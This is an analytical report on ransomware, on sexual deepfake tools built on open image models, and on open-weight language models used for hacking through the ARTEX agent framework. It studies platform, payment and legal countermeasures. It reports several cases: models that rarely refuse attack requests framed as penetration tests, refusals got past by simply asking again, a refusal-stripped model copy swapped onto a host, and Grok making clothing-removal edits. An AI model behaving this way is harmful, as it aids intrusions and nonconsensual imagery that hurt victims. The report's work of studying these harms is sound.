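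As more victims restored their own files, some gangs stopped encrypting data and only stole it. Copying data is quicker and attracts less attention. The share of Coveware's cases that reached encryption or another form of disruption fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 42% in the second, while 76% involved data theft. The gang Silent Ransom targeted law firms, whose clients' secrets are especially valuable. Its members phoned employees, pretending to be technical support, and some walked into offices and copied files from the firms' computers.

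This change is not universal. Sophos found that the share of attacks that ended in encryption rose from 50% to 56%. Veeam had predicted that more gangs would return to encryption because victims of data theft rarely pay. Attackers can also pressure a victim by contacting its customers, and Veeam reports that large customers have sometimes helped pay the ransom.

Other gangs attack more small and medium-sized companies. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how Akira combined record numbers of attacks with lower demands and a higher payment rate than average. Camichel also saw gangs move towards smaller targets, on the theory that these pay faster. But the median victim in Coveware's cases had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the previous quarter.

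Harm did not clearly fall along with revenue. Sophos put the average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, at $1.70 million in its 2026 survey, up 11% from $1.53 million the year before. If the survey is representative, attacks would have had to fall by about 10% to keep total recovery costs level, and most evidence suggests that they rose. Recovery costs also do not fully reflect harms such as the theft of records on nearly 2.7 million patients from the dialysis company DaVita in 2025. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that year caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide.

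## Sexual deepfake tools built on open image models

Since 2025, payment companies, hosting companies and legislators have tried to curb sexual deepfakes with some of the methods used against spam shops and booters. Sexual deepfakes are fake nude or pornographic images of real people, usually made without their consent. Almost all the victims are women or girls, and many are classmates, colleagues or former partners of the person who wants the image. No other misuse of open-weight models has faced as much pressure of this kind.

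### From a downloadable model to a paid service

These tools start with an image model such as Stable Diffusion (2022) or Flux (2024), which turns a written description into a picture. Both are open-weight, so users can run them without the filters that companies put on their online services. A general model can't reproduce the likeness of a private person who isn't in its training data, so users add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that adapts the model to reproduce one person's appearance.

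An image model consists largely of tables of numbers. Retraining a table W with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns would mean adjusting nine million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much narrower tables:

adapted table = W + B × A

If B has 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 3,000 columns, training adjusts only 96,000 numbers, about 1% of the 9 million in a full 3,000-by-3,000 matrix. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making a likeness file can take as few as 20 photographs and as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

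People without the equipment or patience to make deepfakes themselves can use "nudify" services, which are websites, apps or chat bots that turn a photograph into a fake nude. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such websites in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in women. Half mentioned that users needed the subject's consent, but none verified it. An image cost 31 cents on average at the sites' cheapest paid tiers. Many of the operators said they had built on open models, and five sold access to their generator so that customers could open their own nudify sites.

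Nudify businesses rely on ordinary internet companies, which may not know what their customers are selling. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181, which together have more than 40 million visitors a month. That total probably counts people more than once if they used several sites.

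| Service | Sites using it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with a Google account | 12 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| Sign-in with a Google account | 53 of 85 | Lakatos |
| Hosting or delivery by Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 of 85 | Lakatos |
| Delivery by Cloudflare | 104 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Cryptocurrency payments | 17 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| PayPal | 8 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
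| Affiliate programme | 8 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |

Affiliates earn 25–50% of the revenue they bring in, compared with the 30–40% that pill spammers received. One large site claims to have paid its affiliates over $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%, which would mean they brought in at least $6.5 million.

### Likeness files on Civitai

Until May 2025, the main public source of likeness files was Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 files there tagged "Celebrity", uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The team also labelled about 15,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. Of these, 2,083 imitated a real person, and 96%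 of those imitated women.

The count shows how easy the files were to get, not how people used them. The researchers generated no images, and only 14.5% of the celebrity files carried the tag "sexy". But uploaders had a reason to avoid such labels, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people but not files that could produce them. A file could stay up as long as its sample pictures were harmless.

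Payment companies ended that arrangement. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find. It still lost its card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that card payments would stop, and the processor left a day early. On 22 May, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person, however innocent. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

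Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the files to Hugging Face, whose rules also forbid content published without the subject's consent. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. If few other files reappeared in public, the ban made most of the collection much harder to find. It did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and users may well have saved the most popular files first.

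Moving to another large sharing site was harder than changing domain names was for a spam shop, because payment companies pressed those sites too. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a competitor, restricted models of celebrities because of this pressure. Some of the demand may have moved to custom work. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers. Some were offers to train a sexually explicit LoRA to order, a service that researchers had not documented before. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, which is consistent with displacement from Civitai but also with a market that was growing anyway.

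### After MrDeepfakes closed

Reddit's removal of its main deepfake forum led to the creation of MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos. The site opened in February 2018, just over a week after the removal, according to NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community*. By November 2023 it had 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). It closed permanently on 5 May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew service and the site lost data. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

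Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the combined effect of the two events on three other sites: 4chan and two large pornographic forums that they call A and B. They used a synthetic control, which builds a comparison series out of places that the event should not have affected:

effect in week t = posts in the deepfake section − weighted average of posts in other sections

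The researchers chose the weights so that the weighted average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible from November 2024 to late April 2025, then compared the two until the end of September. To judge significance, they repeated the calculation with each of the other sections as the target. A rank of 1 means that no other section departed as sharply from its own comparison series.

| Section | Measure | Weekly difference | Rank |
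|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Forum B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Forum B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

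Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law mostly moved activity elsewhere. The increases are real, but displacement from MrDeepfakes probably explains only a small part of them. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes. If those cover the period from its opening to November 2023, the site averaged about 160 posts a week, less than a quarter of the increase on forum A alone. Forum A also began to rise above its comparison series in mid-March, before both the closure and the law.

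Another possible cause is the rapid improvement of image and video models in 2025, which would have increased posting in deepfake sections and hardly affected the other pornographic sections used for comparison. The 4chan result has a further problem because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the comparison begins. The study therefore can't show that the closure and the law had no effect, since activity might have grown even faster without them. It also counts only people who post, so it would miss a fall in the number of people watching.

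The data show that the threat of the law was not enough to reverse the trend. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal procedure the Act requires, so these figures don't measure how well removal works.

### Advertisements, app stores and lawsuits

The Take It Down Act covers images but not the services that produce them. Meta and the city of San Francisco have sued such services. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram, but other advertisers continued. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms in the months after 10 September. Ten leading nudify sites had over 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six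 months earlier, although MrDeepfakes had closed, Meta had sued and the Take It Down Act had become law in that time.

Even a complete advertising ban might not reduce traffic much. For the ten largest sites in its sample, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributes 2.7% of visits to display advertisements and 3.6% to social media. More than half of visits were direct, and a quarter came from search engines. These figures probably understate advertising's effect, since someone who discovers a site through an advertisement may later return directly. Search engines look like a better target. All three that the institute tested led users to nudify tools from the first page of results, whereas six AI chatbots refused to list any.

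App stores have removed nudify apps mainly after outsiders reported them. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and each company removed more than two dozen. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found such apps in March but none in June, when it repeated the searches. But apps with more innocent descriptions remained. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and could make sexual deepfakes with 109 of them, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026).

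San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of nudify websites in 2024. In July 2026 he turned to the companies that process their payments. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) reports that he gave Apple and Google 28 days to remove 13 apps and cut ties with their developers. Apple and Google are much easier to identify and fine than an anonymous website. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue was able to identify 14 companies behind nudify sites, none of which was registered in a single country with transparent ownership.

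### Card payments that become cryptocurrency

Pressure on payments worked quickly against Civitai because it was an American company with investors and a lawful business to protect. Nudify sites have less to lose and can hide more easily. In the 2011 campaign against spam shops, a test purchase revealed the bank behind a merchant account. But when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process at 28 nudify sites, it found that card options led through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer pays by card and the site receives cryptocurrency, so the bank may never learn what the customer bought.

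Other sites take Telegram Stars, a currency that Telegram users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits people to accept payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

In 2024, Gibson and colleagues had already found widespread use of cryptocurrency. Five of the 20 sites they studied accepted nothing else, and four offered discounts of 10–20% for using it. Sites would hardly give up that much revenue unless cards were expensive or unreliable for them, so the pressure on payments probably costs them money. It may also put off customers who don't own cryptocurrency. Spam shops lost most of their sales when they lost cards, but the new intermediaries save customers from having to learn an unfamiliar way to pay. The intermediaries themselves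 need access to the card networks, so they are a more promising chokepoint than hundreds of separate sites.

Hosting is also concentrated, with Cloudflare and Vercel serving about three quarters of the 181 sites. The institute expects that losing these companies would disrupt many sites at once, but that operators could move quickly to other suppliers. At least 12 groups of sites each have a common operator, so a customer who finds one site closed may reach the same business at another address. MrDeepfakes was more vulnerable because it had a large archive to lose, whereas a nudify site needs only its generator and a web page.

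### Bans on the tools themselves

Britain and the European Union have gone further than the United States by banning the supply of nudify tools. In Britain, creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since 6 February 2026. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to supply the tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported images. Shortly before it passed, 163 of the 181 sites were accessible from Britain, and only two of them checked that users were adults.

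The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers may not offer such a system without adequate safeguards against non-consensual sexual images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) describes an audit of the ten most popular nudification sites, using an AI-generated picture of a fictitious woman. Nine were still accessible from at least two EU countries. Eight of the ten removed clothing from the picture, six undressed the woman completely without payment, and the only safeguard was a box to tick.

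An audit in the first days of a ban measures how many operators obeyed voluntarily, and few are likely to have done so. Regulators have not yet had time to fine anyone or have sites blocked. If they do either, it would be useful to compare traffic from EU countries with traffic from similar countries without a ban.

### Lawful work and private rules

Payment companies can act faster than a regulator, but they set broad rules without democratic approval or court review. Civitai's ban covered respectable portraits of politicians as well as pornographic ones. Tensor.Art restricted all pornographic models, including those that depict nobody real. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how similar pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games, pushed out sexual content, and contrasts this with the real harm done with Civitai's models. Payment companies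 have also long refused service to lawful sex workers, who have little chance to appeal.

The case for private pressure is that the alternatives were slow. Civitai hosted likeness files for two and a half years and removed them within days of losing its card processor. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a narrower rule: sites should require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. This would protect performers who want to license their own likeness. Gibson and colleagues note that some pornography sites already check performers' identity documents and review uploads by hand. Such checks would create sensitive files on the people they protect. A nudify site that had to obtain the subject's consent would also lose most of its customers.

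### The copy at home

All these measures work by denying a business something it needs, such as customers, revenue or a web host. Someone who runs an image model at home needs none of these. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 4chan users usually read a guide, download the tools, generate images on their own computers and share them through anonymous sites. Some make images for strangers in return for admiration rather than money, so people without technical skill can get images without running a model themselves.

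Because xAI controls Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, it could restrict Grok's image generation after people misused it. Nobody can do that to copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 public posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance in a photograph, most of them between the end of December and 11 January. xAI limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards on 14 January. Grok then appears to have stopped making these edits, and requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

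Closing paid services could still prevent a great deal of harm, depending on how many customers would switch:

reduction in images = share made by paid services × share of those images that customers would not replace

If services made 80% of all sexual deepfakes and their customers found another way to make half of those, closing every service would cut the total by 40%, but neither figure is known. A regular on 4chan already has an image model, while a teenager who would pay a dollar to humiliate a classmate may not bother to install one.

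The laws against creating and sharing the images apply to home users, but police can enforce them only if they learn of an image, usually because someone has shared it and the victim has found out.

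## Open-weight language models used for hacking and fraud

Hackers in late 2026 often use language models through agent frameworks. These programs divide an attack into steps, prompt a model for the commands to carry out each step, and run those commands. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published for free in the summer of 2026. The engineer said it was for penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to try to break into their networks. Criminals and state-backed groups soon used it against banks, government agencies and technology companies.

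ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, or to an open-weight one, such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and capable and rarely refuse a request that the user presents as a penetration test. Some attackers gained privileged access to a network less than three hours after choosing their target. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's alert, describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

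There is less evidence about fraud. In a study that Greig cites, Amazon described one ARTEX campaign that used live deepfakes against identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Language models also write personalised phishing and much ordinary spam. An early criminal chatbot, WormGPT, ran on the open-weight model GPT-J and helped subscribers write fraudulent business emails. Its seller closed it in August 2023, after Krebs on Security revealed who was behind it. Cato Networks later found new services using the WormGPT name, one built on the open-weight model Mixtral and another on Grok, a closed model.

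### More attacks on old weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, but the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness.

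The report did not give the number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown. It also does not show how much of the rise depended on open-weight models, because the same frameworks work with closed models. ARTEX, a free program that organises attacks, spread over the same months and may have mattered more than any change in the models.

### A gap of four to seven months

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It matches an open model with a closed one that had similar results and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network had about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thought would take a human expert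 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Similar closed model on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on the 32-step network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one long run on a network | $46 | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with either version of Opus. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But the simulated networks had no defenders, so an attack that works there may fail against a well-protected company.

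These figures may already be out of date. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. If the lag had stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched them between August and November, but AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict this. Closed models have also kept improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two of them had solved AISI's hardest simulated network by 1 December.

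The gap may not matter much for the attacks the NCSC described. An attacker looking for an unpatched server or a forgotten password does not need the strongest model, and the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models suggests that many attackers prefer a cheap one.

### Downloaded models and hosted services

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the requests. But the strongest open models are too large for an ordinary home computer, and many users pay a hosting company to run one for them. The hosting company can look for signs of misuse and close the account, as the developer of a closed model can.

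The FBI's finding about DeepSeek therefore does not show how many attackers run downloaded copies. The FBI's alert describes ARTEX as connecting to outside model providers, which suggests that many attackers pay for open models per request. Those providers could stop some of this misuse the same way they would with a closed model, at least until the attacker finds another host.

Criminals have also used closed models to break into companies. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Researchers learned about the attacks because they received a copy of the hacker's working files.

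Attackers who cannot get their own account may steal one. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy Amazon cloud credentials placed on servers built to attract intruders. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried to use them on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. SecurityWeek reports that another campaign made 80,469 attempts in 11 days to find misconfigured servers that would give free access to commercial models. Amazon also found groups that stole access keys with ARTEX and used those keys to run the AI that searched for more.

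Stolen access to a closed model is easier to stop than use of a downloaded one, because the key's owner or the provider can cancel the key once they notice the theft, and nobody can cancel a download. But as long as stolen keys are easy to find, keeping a model closed does not completely prevent criminals from using it.

### Three leaks of criminal code

Criminals have had permanent access to powerful software before. They had paid thousands of dollars for Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, before its source code leaked in May 2011. Others then used the code to build successors, including Citadel. In June 2013, Microsoft and the FBI acted against more than 1,400 Citadel botnets, which Microsoft linked to over $500 million in losses.

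Nobody could undo the leak, but each Citadel botnet still needed control servers that the authorities could seize. The thieves also had to move stolen money out of victims' accounts. They often used recruits known as money mules, who passed the money on and were much easier to catch than the programmers.

Mirai's author published its code in September 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) traced 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, a sign that many operators were using the code independently. Infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in November 2016. However, these operators were competing for the same poorly protected devices, and Mirai removed rival malware from each device it infected, so a new botnet took some of its machines from existing ones.

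In September 2022, someone leaked the LockBit builder, which generates the program that encrypts a victim's files. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* (2023) examined 396 LockBit samples and found that 312 came from the leaked builder. Many of these used the default settings or changed little, which suggests their users were in a hurry or had little skill.

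LockBit's ransomware builder did not give users a way into a company's network, a site for publishing stolen files or the reputation that persuades victims to pay. LockBit itself lost most of its business after the 2024 police operation, even though anyone could still use its code.

These counts don't measure how much extra crime a leak caused. Some people who used the free code would otherwise have bought a similar program, and Mirai's operators might have written their own. But the cases show that criminals make many copies of leaked code and that most copies still depend on something outside it.

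A language model is more adaptable than any of these programs. Antivirus software can be updated to recognise a leaked encryption program, but a model can write a different one for each attack. However, a model cannot receive a ransom on its own, and it is less useful against a victim who has fixed the weakness it would have exploited.

### ARTEX after its author withdrew it

The best recent test of a recall is the removal of ARTEX, which is software rather than a model but spread in a similar way. Its author removed it from GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, on 8 October 2026, and an English translation appeared there the same day. For *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing copies in November.

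Each ARTEX user runs a control page on a server, and every version shows the same small browser icon, so researchers can find the pages by scanning the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 of them between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The number of new pages rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

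The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the growth. Only 831 pages appeared before the removal, but nearly all of them must have appeared after the end of August, at an average of about 150 a week, so ARTEX was already spreading quickly. News of the attacks probably attracted more users, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether ARTEX would have grown even faster if the original had stayed online.

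The count is also only a rough measure of the number of attackers, because many of the pages belong to researchers and security testers, and a page that moves to a new address counts twice. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports a much lower count from the scanning company Censys, 1,465 servers in early November. Much of the difference probably comes from timing, since Intezer added up almost six months of observations and many pages were short-lived. Both counts miss copies that are not visible from the internet.

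By late November, users had saved the translation as a favourite nearly 18,500 times, compared with an estimated 1,500–2,000 times for the original in its first ten weeks. Developers had also made more than 6,900 copies of it on GitHub. Even if GitHub deleted every copy, people who had already downloaded one would still have it.

### Removing a model from a download site

A site that hosts models could remove one that criminals favour. Suppose the site serves a share *s* of all downloads, and a fraction *d* of the people who would have used it find a copy elsewhere. If offenders use the site as often as everyone else, then:

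reduction in misuse = s × (1 − d)

Suppose the site serves 60% of downloads and 70% of its users find another copy. Misuse falls by 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If 95% find another copy, it falls by 3%. This formula applies only to people who do not already have the model. If those people would have been responsible for half of the misuse, the 18% reduction becomes 9%.

The removal also affects lawful users. If 1,000 of a model's million users were offenders, an 18% reduction would stop 180 of them, and almost 600,000 lawful users would have to look for another copy.

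The fraction *d* probably depends on how many people want the file. After Civitai banned likenesses of real people, users re-uploaded only about 15% of the files to another large site, partly because most of the files interested few people. Thousands of companies and researchers keep copies of a popular language model, so a determined offender is much more likely to find a copy. Removal may therefore work better against a specialised criminal version with few users than against the general model it came from.

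### Computing costs and stolen accounts

An offender with a downloaded model still needs a computer to run it. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and look for signs of hacking. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Such checks would make it harder to rent computing power under a false name, but would not stop someone who has stolen a legitimate customer's account.

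Higher prices are unlikely to deter many attackers. Criminals paid $439 on average for access to a company's network in early 2026. Suppose an attacker tries to break in with AI instead, and that each attempt costs as much as one of AISI's long runs. The attacker saves money if the success rate is above:

cost of an attempt / price of bought access

With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the break-even rate is 1.19 / 439, or about one success in 370 attempts. It is about one in ten with GLM-5.2 and about one in five with Claude Opus. These figures leave out labour and servers, and real networks differ from AISI's, but they show why a cheap model can be more useful to a criminal than a better one. Even if the price of running DeepSeek rose tenfold, the attacker would need only one success in 37 attempts to break even.

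Closing an offender's account may hinder them more than raising the price, especially if it interrupts an attack. The benefit depends on how long they take to replace the account. The groups that Amazon described used stolen keys to find more stolen keys, so they could probably replace an account quickly.

Authorities could also act against the servers that run ARTEX's control pages. About 4,200 pages were online in the last week of Intezer's data. But the median page was reachable for only eight days, and ReversingLabs, another security company, found that ARTEX agents could replace a blocked internet address within minutes. Seizing the servers one at a time would be slow, although a seized server might reveal whom the attacker had targeted.

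A paid version of ARTEX is another target for intervention, since its seller has to collect money. But losing it would only slightly inconvenience its users when free copies can do most of the same things.

### Cashing out and protecting victims

AI can help an attacker steal data or deceive an employee, but the attacker still has to make money from it. Ransomware gangs need victims who will pay and services that will launder the payment. Someone who steals from a bank account needs another account to receive the money. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can block these transfers without knowing which model the criminal used.

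The deepfakes that Amazon observed were an attempt to weaken this defence. If AI lets criminals open exchange accounts under false names, they can replace closed accounts more easily, so closing them does less damage. Exchanges could respond with stricter identity checks, but these would also delay and reject more honest customers.

The evidence is strongest for measures that potential victims take themselves. The NCSC said that organisations could prevent nearly everything it had seen by following good security practice, such as promptly installing updates and protecting passwords. Frameworks such as ARTEX also make so many attempts that they are easy to detect, though the FBI warned that defenders may have little time to react. Like spam filters, these measures work without anyone having to find the attacker, and they work equally well whether the attacker uses an open or a closed model.

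This is only a partial answer, because some organisations still do not follow similar advice after hearing it for many years. ARTEX is good at finding systems that companies tend to neglect, such as old services and websites for suppliers. An attacker can also use a poorly protected supplier to reach a better-protected customer. In one case the FBI described, attackers broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

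### Safeguards before release

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing it. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but users of an open-weight model can often undo this training. The open models AISI tested rarely refused, and when they did, AISI usually got past the refusal by asking again.

In November 2026, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model hosted by the computing company Prime Intellect with a modified copy that was already publicly available. The copy stayed in place for two days. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that it performed as well as the original on the company's tests but refused almost no requests.

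Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models without certain texts relevant to biological weapons. The models remained weak on that subject even after considerable retraining, and did about as well as ordinary models on unrelated subjects. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so a model with access to a search engine might recover some of it.

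Filtering would probably work less well for hacking than for biological weapons. Instructions for making a biological weapon are a small and fairly distinct part of human knowledge, while hacking relies on general programming skills, and a person who repairs a security flaw needs to understand how an attacker would exploit it. A developer that removed all of this would produce a model that was much worse at programming. Filtering is even less promising against fraud, because writing a convincing fraudulent email takes the same skills as writing an honest one.

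Researchers have also tried to design safeguards that survive retraining. These can make misuse harder, but later testers have often defeated safeguards that looked strong in their designers' own tests. Developers cannot treat good results against known attacks as a guarantee, because they cannot repair a published model when someone finds a new attack.

Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become if someone modified it to cause harm. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. Such a test gives a better estimate of the risk than measuring how often the original model refuses, but it may underestimate the risk if criminals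 later combine the model with better tools, as they did with ARTEX.

### The dispute over open release

The main argument for restricting release is that developers cannot take back a model once they publish it, whereas they can still publish one after waiting six months. AISI also notes that open release removes most of the ways a developer can detect misuse and ban users.

Delaying a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. Suppose organisations repair 10% of their remaining vulnerable systems each month. After six months, 53% of those systems would still be vulnerable (0.9^6), so an attacker with the new model would find about half as many targets. The benefit would be much smaller if organisations repaired only 2% a month, because 89% would still be vulnerable. A delay therefore helps most when developers give defenders early access to the model and defenders repair the weaknesses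 they find.

Supporters of openness answer that restrictions would also take a useful tool away from defenders. A bank or hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company, and can keep using it if the developer stops supporting it. Researchers can examine and modify the model in ways that a closed service does not allow. According to Lawfare, security researchers are getting better at using open models to find software flaws, even when stronger closed models exist.

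Finding flaws protects people only if someone repairs them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. By early November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. This is good news for defenders, but companies still have to install the repairs, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

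The two sides also disagree about what to compare a new model with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that a model should be judged by the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. By this standard, publishing another model about as good as DeepSeek's would probably add little to hacking, because criminals can already use DeepSeek and some have access to stronger closed models through stolen accounts.

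That argument is much weaker for a model that is clearly better than anything people can already download. Developers who apply it to one release at a time can also end up accepting too much risk, because each model might add only a little compared with the last one, while ten successive releases add a lot. A developer could address this by comparing a new model with those available a year earlier as well as with its current rivals.

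Restrictions in one country would have limited reach. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, and a British or American rule could not force a Chinese company to withhold its next model. Such a rule could still delay attackers' access to stronger models if Western developers were ahead, and AISI's measurements suggest they were ahead by several months. The benefit of that delay depends on whether, and how soon, Chinese developers would publish a similar model.
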